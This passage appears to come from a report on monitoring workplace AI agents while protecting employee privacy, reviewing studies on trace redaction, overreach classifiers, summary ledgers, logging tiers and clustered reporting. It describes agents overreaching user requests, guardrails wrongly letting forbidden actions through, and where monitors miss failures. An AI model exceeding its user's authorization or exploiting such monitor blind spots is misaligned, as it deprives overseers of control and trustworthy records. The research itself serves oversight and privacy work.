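Employees seem especially willing to hide what a trace reveals about how they work. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had conducted using an AI interviewer, looking for cases in which AI hid something about the worker. Workers created or accepted this effect in 93 percent of cases where AI hid their uncertainty, and in 82 percent of cases where it hid how little effort they had made. They were much more protective of their personal voice and their ability to stand behind the finished work.

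An agent's log would preserve questions and failed attempts that don't appear in the finished work. This gives employees a motive to keep them out of the log, though the interviews are mostly about the impression people make on colleagues and clients. The interviews lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and another AI model did most of the coding. Two people checked 50 transcripts and agreed with about 85 percent of the model's judgements on whether an effect was present.

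Unreported errors could do more damage than vague prompts, because some errors do not show up in a trace. If the repaired export put two new starters in the wrong tax band, the log would still show a successful run, and Dana might be the only person who noticed. She would then have to decide whether to report a mistake in work she had approved. None of the studies of AI use measured whether monitoring makes people less likely to report an agent's errors.

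In a 1996 study of hospital nursing units, Amy Edmondson expected better-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She concluded that nurses on those teams were more willing to report mistakes, while nurses elsewhere feared blame. Similarly, a company that punishes employees for their agents' errors might see fewer reports and wrongly conclude that its agents had improved. The study supports this explanation, but it was small and concerned blame by managers, not electronic logs, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in an office.

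A monitoring notice can discourage employees from reporting harmful actions by an agent if it assigns blame too readily. The first version of the default notice that Canale and Soulis wrote for their detector said that users were responsible for any action an agent took on their computer. They removed that sentence because it could misstate the law in countries such as France, where an employee's liability to the employer is limited. It would also have given an employee who discovered a harmful action a good reason not to report it.

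### Deterrence and clear notice

Monitoring can also deter misconduct. In a field experiment by Nagin and colleagues (2002), a company that raised money by telephone varied how often it checked its callers' claims of success. Some employees cheated more when they saw fewer checks, although many did not change their behaviour. Almog and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that workers respond strategically to monitoring. Siegel and colleagues also cite studies in which monitoring reduced misconduct, although in their own pooled result it was associated with slightly more misconduct (a correlation of 0.09).

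These findings are compatible with Thiel's because the kind of monitoring differs. Nagin's company checked one specific claim that employees had a financial reason to falsify. An employer that similarly checks whether anyone has told an agent to export salary data might well deter a thief. Scoring everyone's approval times adds little deterrence and gives honest employees a reason to resent the system or work around it.

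Openness probably helps, since Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes among workers whose employers monitored transparently. Employers in Europe are legally required to give notice in any case. But workers with better attitudes may still stop using the approved tool, and a notice may deter some from using it. SHRM reports that in a survey by the software company SnapLogic, 22 percent of workers said they would not use AI if they had to disclose it, though they might act differently under an actual rule. Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that blanket disclosure rules will produce compliant statements without ending concealment, but they did not test such a rule.

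Who can see the record may matter more than how the employer explains it. In the Upwork experiment, the software recorded every changed answer in all three groups. Workers used the AI more when the person judging them could not see those changes, but reassuring them that this person thought well of them made no difference. This is another reason to keep agents' traces away from managers, and to tell employees that managers can't see them. A company could test this by giving managers in some departments access to reports that name employees a few months before managers in others, then comparing how much work employees still do with the approved agent and how many agent errors they report.

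## How much can be removed from the records before oversight fails?

An employer can also record less, which leaves less that anyone could use against an employee. How much it can leave out depends on what the supervisor has to do. Someone supervising Dana's agent may need to notice that a run went wrong, find the step that caused it, repair the damage, or judge whether the agent did more than Dana asked. A status code may be enough to notice a failed run, but judging whether the agent did more than Dana asked usually requires her own words or a summary of them that the supervisor can trust.

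Researchers have begun to test this by removing parts of traces and giving the rest to a language model or a diagnostic program. Most of these experiments date from 2026 and use invented data, so they are better at showing which kinds of information matter than at predicting error rates in a real office.

### Detecting a failure and finding its cause

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, measured separately how well models notice a failure and how well they find its source. They generated 312 traces of an artificial workflow in which a chain of components, including a planner, a memory and a tool call, has to update one ticket, document or order. Everything works in 96 of the traces, while in the other 216 one component picks a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so nothing visibly fails at that point. Some steps later, another component looks up the reference, the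 update changes the wrong record, and a final check finds the mismatch.

Five language models (Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) read six versions of each trace and had to report whether the trace contained a fault and, if so, which step had introduced it.

The researchers scored detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that contain a fault) and recall (the share of faulty traces that the monitor flags). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so only a monitor with no misses and no false alarms scores 100 percent. F1 can be misleadingly high when most traces are faulty. In this set, a monitor that flagged all 312 traces would have perfect recall and 69 percent precision, giving it an F1 score of 82 percent.

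The table gives the range across the five models. OpenInference is a set of conventions for AI traces that builds on OpenTelemetry.

| Version of the trace | What it keeps | Detection (F1) | Originating step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the hidden answers | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata | Component names, step types, status, links between steps, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
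| OpenTelemetry and OpenInference (two versions) | Fields that fit the general conventions | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structural | Step numbers, types, status and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |
| Content redacted | The same outline plus component names, with every input and output blanked | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |

With the metadata version, the models detected nearly every failure but almost never found its source. In 97.9 percent of their wrong answers, they chose the update that changed the wrong record, where the error took effect. An investigator who could see Dana's approval but not the content of earlier steps might likewise blame her click for an error the agent had made ten steps before.

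The benchmark's "metadata" also covers more than the name suggests, because it includes tool arguments. For Dana's agent, these would be the text of the database query and the addresses on the emails. An employer that leaves content recording off has records closer to the structural version, on which the weakest model detected faults hardly better than a monitor that flagged everything.

Zhu and Pu then removed one group of fields at a time to see which content the models needed. When they removed the decision, meaning the reference that the faulty component chose, no model found any of the originating steps. This is partly due to the design, because the faulty traces come in pairs that become identical without the decision, so no reader could have got more than half of them right.

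Removing tool inputs, outputs and state changes did little harm. The models still found the source in 81.2 to 100 percent of cases, and four of the five did at least as well as with the full trace. They found it in 86.1 to 100 percent of cases when the trace kept only four groups of fields: component names, the decision, the table linking references to records, and the values compared in the final check.

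This is encouraging for an employer that wants to log less, because the essential field was a short code, while personal details tend to collect in inputs and outputs. But in these workflows, every decision that caused a failure was, by design, a choice of code. An office agent can also fail by misreading a sentence, and a log without inputs would leave out that part of the evidence.

Real failures are also much harder to trace. Zhu and Pu gave the same models 218 traces from a public collection of agent failures. The models found the decisive step in 9.6 to 24.3 percent of cases with full traces, and in none with the content blanked.

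That collection comes from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports a smaller loss in its own test. The test removed the inputs to each step, such as the task instruction and messages from other agents, but kept the outputs. Accuracy in finding the decisive step fell from 30 to 19 percent, and to 17 percent when the description of the system was also removed. An agent's outputs probably repeat enough of its inputs for a reader to reconstruct some of them. For the same reason, an employer gains less by deleting the prompt field, since the model's reasoning in Dana's trace also mentions the hospital.

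Even a complete record, then, often doesn't show what caused an error. Zhu and Pu tested whether models report this by giving them pairs of identical-looking traces with different causes, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When very little information remained, no model settled on one cause. When more remained, though still not enough, Claude Opus 5 settled on one in 12.5 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 percent, GPT-5.5 in 87.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Instructing the models to rule out alternatives first helped Claude Opus 5 and the two GPT models but made no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max.

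A half-redacted trace could be riskier for an employee than a nearly empty one, because it leaves enough detail for a monitor to produce a confident but unsupported explanation. Employers that redact traces should test whether their monitor reports when a trace contains too little information to support a conclusion.

### Tasks that appear to succeed

Every fault in TelemetrySuffBench ended in a failed check, and the metadata version kept the status of that check. The near-perfect detection scores therefore show that models can recognise a reported failure, but not that metadata reveals misconduct in a task that appears to succeed. Dana's export at 22:31 ran without errors, and it would have done so even if the agent had read every salary in the company.

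Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, included a fault of this quieter kind among the ten types they inserted into five multi-agent applications, with 25 runs of each type. The models diagnosing the faults received one line per step, with its duration, status, output size and a short text preview. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the right fault among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 runs when a tool returned an error, but in 1 of 25 when a guardrail, a check that should block forbidden requests, wrongly let one through.

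The models usually reported no fault in those runs. A wrongful pass looks the same in the record as a legitimate one unless the reader knows that the guardrail should have refused the request. Giving the models a normal run for comparison did not help, because the guardrail had passed that one too.

Agents may often commit violations in tasks that they complete successfully. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined simulated airline and retail customer service by three models. In between 27 and 78 percent of the tasks that the benchmark counted as successes, the model committed some breach, such as acting against company policy or misstating it. GPT-5 made most of these judgements, and the researchers also checked 131 cases by hand.

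In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 traces with a perfect result contained at least one procedural violation. Many violations were trivial. The most frequent one across the study's Claude traces was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. This count is therefore a poor measure of how often agents do something dangerous, but it shows that an employer cannot treat a successful status as proof that the agent behaved properly.

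### Repairing a mistake without knowing the customer's name

Xu and colleagues studied diagnosis and also checked whether a proposed repair worked. They used 240 runs of three data-processing workflows with invented customers. They had inserted a fault in 210 of the runs, and the other 30 were normal. Software inside the organisation used each of 15 sets of rules to prepare an export, which is a version of the trace for someone else to diagnose.

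A diagnostic program read the export and could propose a small change to the workflow's settings. A trusted program applied the change to a copy of the data, reran the workflow and compared the output with the correct one. The researchers then tried to use the same export to identify which of 32 customers the request concerned.

The approaches differ, for example, when a workflow should deliver 64 records belonging to customer A, but its filter selects customer B and it delivers 16 of B's records instead.

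- In the *raw* trace, the diagnostic program sees that the request names A and the records belong to B. It corrects the filter, and the rerun delivers A's 64 records.
- *Pattern-based redaction* searches for strings that look like email addresses, account numbers and so on, and replaces them with placeholders. The program can no longer tell whether the request and the records match, so it changes nothing. But the redaction misses an encoded copy of A's email address in a notification, and the researchers' matching program identifies A.
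- *Removing selected fields*, such as the owner's name and email address, has the same two results for the repair and for the leftover address.
- *Comparison facts* are the results of comparisons that the organisation's software makes before it takes the names out. The export lists that none of the records belong to the requested customer and that they all have the same owner. The program chooses the setting "use the requested customer". The trusted program still has the original request, so the repair works although the diagnostic program never learns who A is.
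- *Pseudonyms* replace A and B with two different tokens that are valid only for this run. The program compares the tokens itself and makes the same repair.

The table gives the results for all runs. Some faults left the output correct, so doing nothing would have scored 20 in the second column. Presidio is a widely used open-source tool for removing personal data.

| Export | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Requested customer singled out, of 240 | Requested customer directly exposed, of 240 |
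|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Selected fields removed | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Presidio, default settings | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms for one run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

The raw trace singled out fewer customers than the redacted ones because the matching program had to rank the right customer alone in first place, and a raw trace usually names several customers, who then tie. In the example, A tied with two others. Pattern-based redaction removed the other names but left the encoded address, so A ranked first alone. The raw trace still exposed the right customer in every run, as the last column shows, so the figure of 65 is not evidence that it is safer.

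The zeros also need some caution because the researchers declared in advance which forms of identifier the matching programs would search for, and wrote the pseudonym rules to cover the same forms. They did not test a more inventive attacker.

One attack the researchers tested doesn't use names. The attacker already knows roughly how much business each customer does and can look up how many rows each has in the database. The export includes the number of rows that the filter selected, so if only one customer has that many, the attacker can identify the customer. This worked in 97 of 240 runs under each of the 15 sets of rules, including the metadata-only export, which contained no names. Removing seven count fields from the comparison-fact export made the attack fail in all 240 runs, and the program still completed all 210 repairs.

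Comparison facts have their own weakness, because someone must decide in advance which comparisons a reader will need. A second, independently written diagnostic program produced correct output in all 42 faulty runs with pseudonyms, but in only 39 with comparison facts. In two of the failures, the export lacked a setting that the program needed. In the third, the facts included a mismatch between two sums of money that differed only because the records belonged to different customers. The program classified this mismatch as a second fault and could not select between two repairs.

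Pseudonyms avoid this by letting the reader make new comparisons, but they can also make it easier to connect one trace with another. In one of the three workflows, a program looking for traces about the same customer and data ranked a true pair above a false one 96 percent of the time with pseudonyms and 66 percent of the time with comparison facts. When the pseudonyms stayed the same across runs, the program ranked the true pair higher every time in all three workflows.

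### From customers to employees

Xu and colleagues hid the identities of the customers whose data the agents handled, but they did not try to hide the identity of an employee who directs an agent. An employer therefore cannot use their figures to judge how well the same method would hide Dana's identity.

Comparing records first and removing names afterwards should also work here, because many questions about an employee's run have a yes-or-no answer. Software inside the payroll company could check whether the instruction named each recipient of an email, or whether the agent opened tables that the task did not require. It could then pass on the answers without the names. The result about lasting pseudonyms probably applies here too. If Dana had a permanent code, anyone who identified her in one session would know which other sessions were hers.

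In office work, the exact time or the number of prompts can identify an employee, just as a row count can identify a customer. For example, only one person in payroll may have been online at 21:47. An employer could use less precise values, such as the date without the hour, but nobody appears to have measured how much that would weaken a monitor of office agents.

Names in employees' prompts are harder to remove than customer numbers, because customer numbers have a predictable form. Software that removes names from prose still misses many of them. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested several tools on legal case narratives for prosecutors who decide on charges without seeing a suspect's race. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6 percent of cases, and Presidio in 71.3 percent. GABRIEL, another OpenAI tool, missed at least one in 22.8 percent when run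 with GPT-5.4. The comparison was meant to show that the study's own tool performs better than these. Because a single missed name counts as a failure, a long case file also offers more chances to fail than a three-line prompt does.

Even a perfect tool of this kind would not remove Dana's remark about the hospital, which contains no name but could still identify her to colleagues.

### Did the agent do more than the employee asked?

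Some tests of overreach depend entirely on what the user said. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions off partway and had another model play the user from there. In one scenario, the user only asks questions, such as why a piece of code is slow, and never requests a change. An agent that rewrites the code has overreached, though the same edit would be right if the user had asked for it. Of three models, Kimi K3 did this most often, at about twice the rate of the second. The judges had to read the user's earlier messages to establish what the user wanted, but scored only what the agent did afterwards.

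The most direct evidence on what a monitor needs comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier that the product uses to check risky actions before the coding agent carries them out. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tool results. Anthropic compared this set of inputs with others.

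Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at recognising real cases of overreach. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence. When given only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of each effect is unclear.

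This is inconvenient for an employer, because a monitor like this one needs the message in which Dana mentioned the hospital. It could do without other parts of the trace, such as the fourteen salaries that the database returned and the reasoning in which the model speculated about her evening.

Withholding an employee's request from the monitor could reduce her privacy. Anthropic's classifier blocks an action when it flags possible overreach, and the agent usually tries another way. A monitor that checks traces after the run instead sends the ones it flags to an analyst. If it raised more false alarms because it lacked employees' requests, analysts would open more traces of people whose agents had done nothing wrong.

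Overreach is hard to judge even with the user's instruction. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of overreach and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The sample is small, but this kind of error makes it hard to argue for keeping only a few keywords from the instruction, because the dispute is about how much the user's words permit.

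Approvals record what an employee agreed to, but they are evidently weak proof that the employee wanted the action, so an employer has reason not to delete the instruction and rely on them instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request per session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, which may have made them less careful.

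The same announcement describes an improvement that required no more information about the user. After tests by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Across Apollo's tests, the share of harmful actions the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

### Can a summary replace the employee's words?

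A summary could keep the substance of an instruction and drop the rest. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors can work from summaries of whole traces. A small language model turned each of 900 benchmark traces into a "ledger", a factual account of about 1,100 tokens listing the agent's actions, recipients, amounts and results. The model was not told which rules would be checked later. A second copy of the model then read only the ledger and judged whether the agent had broken a given rule.

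The monitor did at least as well with ledgers as with full traces on all eight sets of rules, and significantly better on four. One rule, which forbids the agent to email anyone whose address the user did not mention, concerns a mistake like the one with Dana's first draft. The researchers measured how often the monitor gave a higher suspicion score to a trace that broke this rule than to one that did not. Guessing would give 50 percent. The monitor reached 84 percent with ledgers, compared with 59 percent for the same model with full traces and 63 percent for a larger model.

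A script-extracted list of tool calls, without the user's messages, reached 48 percent on the same rule. Nobody can check the rule without knowing whom the user mentioned, but the logs also lacked the arguments of the tool calls, so the missing messages may not explain the whole failure.

Adding the full log of actions back to the ledger made the monitor perform worse on two sets of rules. Along with Anthropic's comparison, this suggests that employers can record less and still supervise agents well, at least with monitors that lose track of long documents.

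The ledgers failed in ways that matter to employees. They did worse than full traces on two rules, one against passing on private information and one against making transactions or sharing data without a request. Both rules depended on what a message said and whether the user had asked for something. The ledgers also lost evidence in long files and command outputs. In a simulated telephone company where customers could operate tools themselves, the ledgers often omitted who had taken an action, which caused most of the false alarms on one rule. If Dana corrected a row by hand during the agent's run, a monitor using such a record could attribute her change to the agent, or the agent's change to her.

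A ledger is not anonymous either, because it has to keep recipients, amounts and file names to be useful. Nagarajan and colleagues state that it needs the same access controls as the trace. They also advise organisations to keep the original traces, because every later check will miss any fact the ledger left out, and to have a person review the original before any decision with serious consequences. An employer that follows this advice uses less computing and gives its monitors less to read, but stores more about its employees than before.

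Summaries can capture what a user wanted reasonably well. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse of agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, including the user's intent, and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic's reviewers found 96 percent of the individual summaries accurate enough to judge whether the activity was harmful, and 98 percent complete enough. But Anthropic was looking for spam and fraud by users. A summary such as "the user wants a payroll export repaired" would be complete enough for that purpose, but it would omit the one condition that an agent would break by emailing Martin.

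Employees could also state the limits on an agent separately from the reasons for them. In *ScopeBench* (2026), the judge receives the user's request with a written statement of what the agent may do, and has to cite the action and the clause it violated. Such a statement need not include private reasons, such as someone's health. But *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list forbidden actions, so the agent has to infer the limits from context, and anyone who reviews its work later has to do the same.

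Reviewers can also disagree when they have all the context. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), human and automated judgements of overreach agreed in 97 percent of a validation sample. Where they differed, the automated judge could treat surrounding information as permission while the human read the request more narrowly. A summary writer has to settle such ambiguities before the reviewer sees them, so a summary that records only the writer's interpretation may hide the ambiguity from the reviewer.

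None of these experiments removed the private details from an instruction and then measured how well a monitor judged overreach. An employer could run that test on its own flagged sessions, and the answer would probably differ from sentence to sentence. In Dana's message, the employer could delete the mention of the hospital if the record kept the eight o'clock deadline. It would have to keep the request about Martin, because that request limits what the agent may do. It could replace his name and Priya's with codes, and a monitor could still check each email's recipients against them. The analyst would still learn that someone in payroll wanted to keep a draft from a colleague.

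## How can agents be monitored with less exposure of employees?

An employer that already keeps only the records its monitor needs can still change where that data goes and who reads it. Engineers have built systems that remove details before logging, use software instead of people to read traces, report only on groups, or detect agents without opening any prompts. Employers can use these designs to answer different questions, so they may need more than one.

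### Stripping fields before they reach the log

Some companies put a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The agent asks for permission before it sends an email or opens a file, and the checkpoint records its decision in a log whose entries nobody can later change or delete. Auditors value that permanence, but it also makes the log a bad place for an employee's private details.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a way to keep those details out. Oswal and a co-author build the system at Aurite, a company that runs it in a few private pilots, so the evidence for it comes from its makers.

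The system sorts every field of an action into one of three tiers:

- *Policy* fields reach the checkpoint unchanged, because a rule may need them and they do not identify anyone. The size of an email is an example.
- *Derived* fields reach it only as a projection, a less revealing value computed from the original. From "Jane.Doe@Customer.COM" the software keeps "customer.com", which is enough to enforce a rule against emailing outsiders.
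- *Payload* fields, such as the subject line, never leave the environment where the agent runs.

Other projections reduce a payee to a yes or no for whether it is on the approved list, a web address to its host name or general shape, and a file path to its folder. If nobody has classified a field, the software treats it as payload. Forgetting to classify a field therefore exposes nothing, but it makes a rule fail to match, which an administrator will notice.

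The software on the agent's side computes a hash of the complete set of fields before removing anything. A hash is a short string that can be recomputed from the same data but not turned back into it. The log stores this hash beside the reduced fields. If someone later produces the original email, an auditor can hash it and check whether it matches, including the subject line that the log never contained.

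Because the software hashes the full data before reducing it, the company can reclassify a field later without invalidating old entries. If the software hashed the reduced version, every change to the tiers would change what the hashes covered, and an auditor would need to know which tiers applied on each date.

The table applies Oswal's classification of emails to the first message that Dana's agent drafted, with an invented subject and size.

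| Field | Original | Tier | What reaches the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The payroll mailing list | Derived | The company's own domain |
| Subject | "Export draft for checking" | Payload | Nothing |
| Attachments | One spreadsheet | Derived | The number 1 |
| Size | 2,048 bytes | Policy | 2,048 bytes |

The log also gets the hash, so it no longer reveals what the email was about. But it no longer shows the agent's mistake either, because the mailing list and Priya's address have the same domain, and the entry for the email Dana refused looks just like the entry for the one she approved. Although the checkpoint could stop payroll data from leaving the company, it could not stop the data from reaching Martin.

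To catch that mistake, the payroll company would need another projection, such as the number of people an address reaches or whether Dana had named the recipient. Oswal considers the yes-or-no answer about payees the best existing projection because it reveals exactly what is needed to apply the rule. An answer about whether Dana had named the recipient would be just as limited, like the comparison facts in the repair experiments. But a program would have to read her instruction to produce that answer, and none of Oswal's projections does that.

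How much the design hides depends on the rules a company wants to enforce. In Aurite's example rules, 11 of 19 fields reach the checkpoint unchanged, six reach it as projections and two don't reach it at all. Oswal emphasises that the six projected fields are the ones that identify people, but another company's rules might require more information.

An early version of one projection leaked record numbers. It was supposed to replace them in file paths, but it recognised only numbers that stood alone between slashes, so a sample file called "patient-record-778812" passed through unchanged. A test caught the leak because it searched the whole output for the number, not just the field where it belonged. The developers then dropped file names altogether, so rules can no longer distinguish files in the same folder. Oswal advises discarding a whole component instead of cleaning it, since cleaning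 works only for formats somebody anticipated. Folder names still get through, and one like "dana-grievance" contains no number for the software to replace.

The design also requires trust in the software on the agent's side. Only that software has access to the full data, so the checkpoint cannot verify that it hashed the real email. Oswal replies that the customer runs this software and would be forging evidence about itself. That answer is reasonable when an outside auditor is checking the customer, but it is weaker in a dispute between Dana and her employer, because the employer runs the software and a forgery would harm Dana.

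A hash can also confirm a guess. Someone who knew everything about an email except its recipient could try each colleague's address until the hash matched. Mixing a secret random value into the data before hashing would prevent this, but Oswal's formula does not include one.

Finally, an administrator can undo the protection from a console. If they reclassified the subject line from payload to policy, every later subject line would go to the log. This would not block any email or change a rule that anyone might notice. Oswal's remedy is a "floor", a limit on the agent's side that can only reduce the data that leaves, but it is off by default.

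Removing sensitive details from the log does not change what the agent sends to its tools, and other companies may keep their own records of that data. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 20 everyday requests. Between 81 and 88 percent of their tool calls included sensitive details that the tool did not need. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned anxiety and panic attacks. Even when the models were told to protect privacy, 36 to 76 percent of calls still included such details.

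Li and Xu's program rewrites each call before it goes out. For a weather query, it replaces the name and address of a cancer hospital with the city. This reduced exposure by 81 to 92 percent on their own measure, and the calls remained valid. But the program's standard pattern-based detector found only about 43 percent of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for agents that read a screen. A program on the user's computer removes or masks whatever the task does not require before the screen's contents reach a remote model. Users have to trust that program, and at work the employer usually controls the computer it runs on.

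### Letting software read first

None of this shows whether an agent did more than its user asked, because checking that usually requires reading the user's own words. An employer can have an automated monitor read them and let people open only the sessions it flags, as OpenAI does with its staff's coding agents. How much privacy this gives employees depends mostly on how many false alarms the monitor raises.

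The following figures are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic. A company has 2,000 employees who each run 20 agent sessions a day, which makes 40,000 sessions. Two of them contain a real incident. The monitor catches 90 percent of incidents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of ordinary sessions. The number of sessions that people open each day is then:

(2 × 0.9) + (39,998 × 0.001) = 1.8 + 40.0 ≈ 42

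Over 220 working days, that comes to about 9,200 sessions, or 4.6 per employee. The company could add a second filter that rechecks the flagged sessions and removes 90 percent of the false alarms while keeping 90 percent of the true ones.

| | One filter | Two filters |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents flagged per day | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| False alarms per day | 40 | 4 |
| Sessions that people open per day | 42 | 5.6 |
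| Sessions opened per employee per year | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of incidents caught | 90% | 81% |
| Incidents missed per year, of 440 | 44 | 84 |

With one filter, people open about 23 sessions for every real incident they find. Adding the second filter reduces this to between three and four, but 40 more incidents are missed each year. A company might accept that for emails that go to the wrong colleague but not for agents that switch off security alerts. It could send alerts about those agents straight to a person.

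The false-alarm rate matters far more than the others. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary sessions instead of 0.1 percent, people would open about 44 sessions per employee each year. Even 0.1 percent may be optimistic. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. At that rate, if each session had 20 actions and errors were independent, about 8 percent of ordinary sessions would contain at least one false alarm, or roughly 3,000 sessions a day. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has to open a session when that classifier blocks an action. Still, it suggests that employers should measure false alarms per session before telling employees how rarely anyone will read their work.

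Flag rates also differ widely between employees. A monitor that looks for unusual access to sensitive data will flag payroll staff more often than designers. If it flagged Dana's ordinary sessions ten times as often as the average, people would open about 44 of them a year.

The second filter may perform worse than assumed, because it receives only sessions that the first has already misjudged, and a similar model is likely to make the same mistakes. The second filter would probably help more if it had different information. For example, the first could check only tool calls, and the second could check the employee's instruction to determine whether she had asked for the action.

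Reviewers discover false alarms when they open flagged sessions, but missed incidents are much harder to count. If the company opened ten random unflagged sessions every working day, it could expect to find one missed incident in about 90 years, while reading 2,200 innocent sessions a year. It would do better to plant invented incidents, run by invented employees, and count how many the monitor catches. This exposes no real employees, but it is a good test only if the invented sessions resemble real ones.

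An analyst can also investigate a flag without seeing the whole trace. They could start with the suspicious tool call and the rule it may have broken, then ask for the instruction only if those don't settle the matter. For Dana's first email, the analyst would see the mailing list and her refusal, and could close the case without reading about the hospital.

This design protects employees from human readers, but the software still reads everything. If an outside company runs the model, that company receives the text too. Employees must also trust whoever writes the monitor's instructions. Adding an instruction to flag complaints about managers would hardly change the daily total, so someone outside the security team should be able to read the instructions and see when they change.

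### Reporting on groups instead of people

Some questions are not about individual sessions at all. An employer that wants to know which tools keep failing doesn't need to know who was using them. Anthropic built a system for questions like this about its chatbot, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted help with, leaving out private details.
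2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups the answers whose numbers lie close together. This step is called clustering.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
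5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

The model might summarize Dana's session as "repair a payroll export". An analyst would see only a cluster called something like "fix faulty data exports" and the number of sessions in it.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category. An audit of its results for 5,000 real conversations found no cluster that contained private information. It is also cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, although an agent's trace is usually longer than a chat and would probably cost more to process.

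Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each without reading any of them. Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the specialists could not identify anyone, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz show that layered safeguards without a formal guarantee can still leak one person's details, so they doubt that the audit settles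 whether users can be identified.

The audit provides little evidence about use inside a company, because the published studies excluded business customers and the specialists were strangers looking for one person among very many users. Martin would be looking at a handful of people whose jobs and habits he already knows.

Workplace products therefore rely heavily on a minimum group size, the smallest number of people for which they will show a result. The employer's administrator chooses this number in Viva Insights, Microsoft's workplace analytics product, and must set it to at least five, according to Microsoft's guide *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*. Microsoft's dashboard on the use of its assistant, Copilot, has a default minimum of ten.

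Such minimums work badly in small teams. Suppose payroll has six people, the minimum is five, and Martin asks how many sessions needed repeated corrections. The total for all six is 30. He then filters by a job grade that leaves out only Dana, and the total is 19. Both groups meet the minimum, so the software shows both totals, and Martin can subtract to find that 11 of the sessions were Dana's.

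Hidden categories can also expose people. Anthropic gives the example of a report that classifies 70 of 100 conversations as showing low frustration and 29 as medium. The system hides the remaining category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a breach unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, which it might in a team of six.

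When everyone in a group has the same result, a report on the group reveals each person's result without any subtraction. If it shows that all six payroll employees approved emails without opening them, Martin knows what each of them did.

An employer can reduce these risks by rounding the numbers and by fixing the groups in advance, so that nobody can add or remove one person. It can also raise the minimum group size, but with a minimum of ten, the payroll team would disappear from the reports unless the company merged it with another department. Merging would protect Dana better but make the reports less useful for fixing payroll's tools.

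Clustering can also make monitoring less accurate. Readers cannot see the conversations, so they can seldom tell when the model has miscategorized one. Anthropic also warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. If an employer asked "What did the employee find difficult?", the report would show difficulties throughout the company. To avoid this, the question should allow "nothing notable" as an answer.

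Clustering also tends to miss rare events. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it only identifies patterns across many conversations. It would miss the two incidents among 40,000 sessions in the example above. Clustering is better at finding behaviour that looks harmless in each session but suspicious across many. Anthropic used Clio to uncover a network of automated accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules. An employer could similarly discover that agents in several departments had started to skip the same security check.

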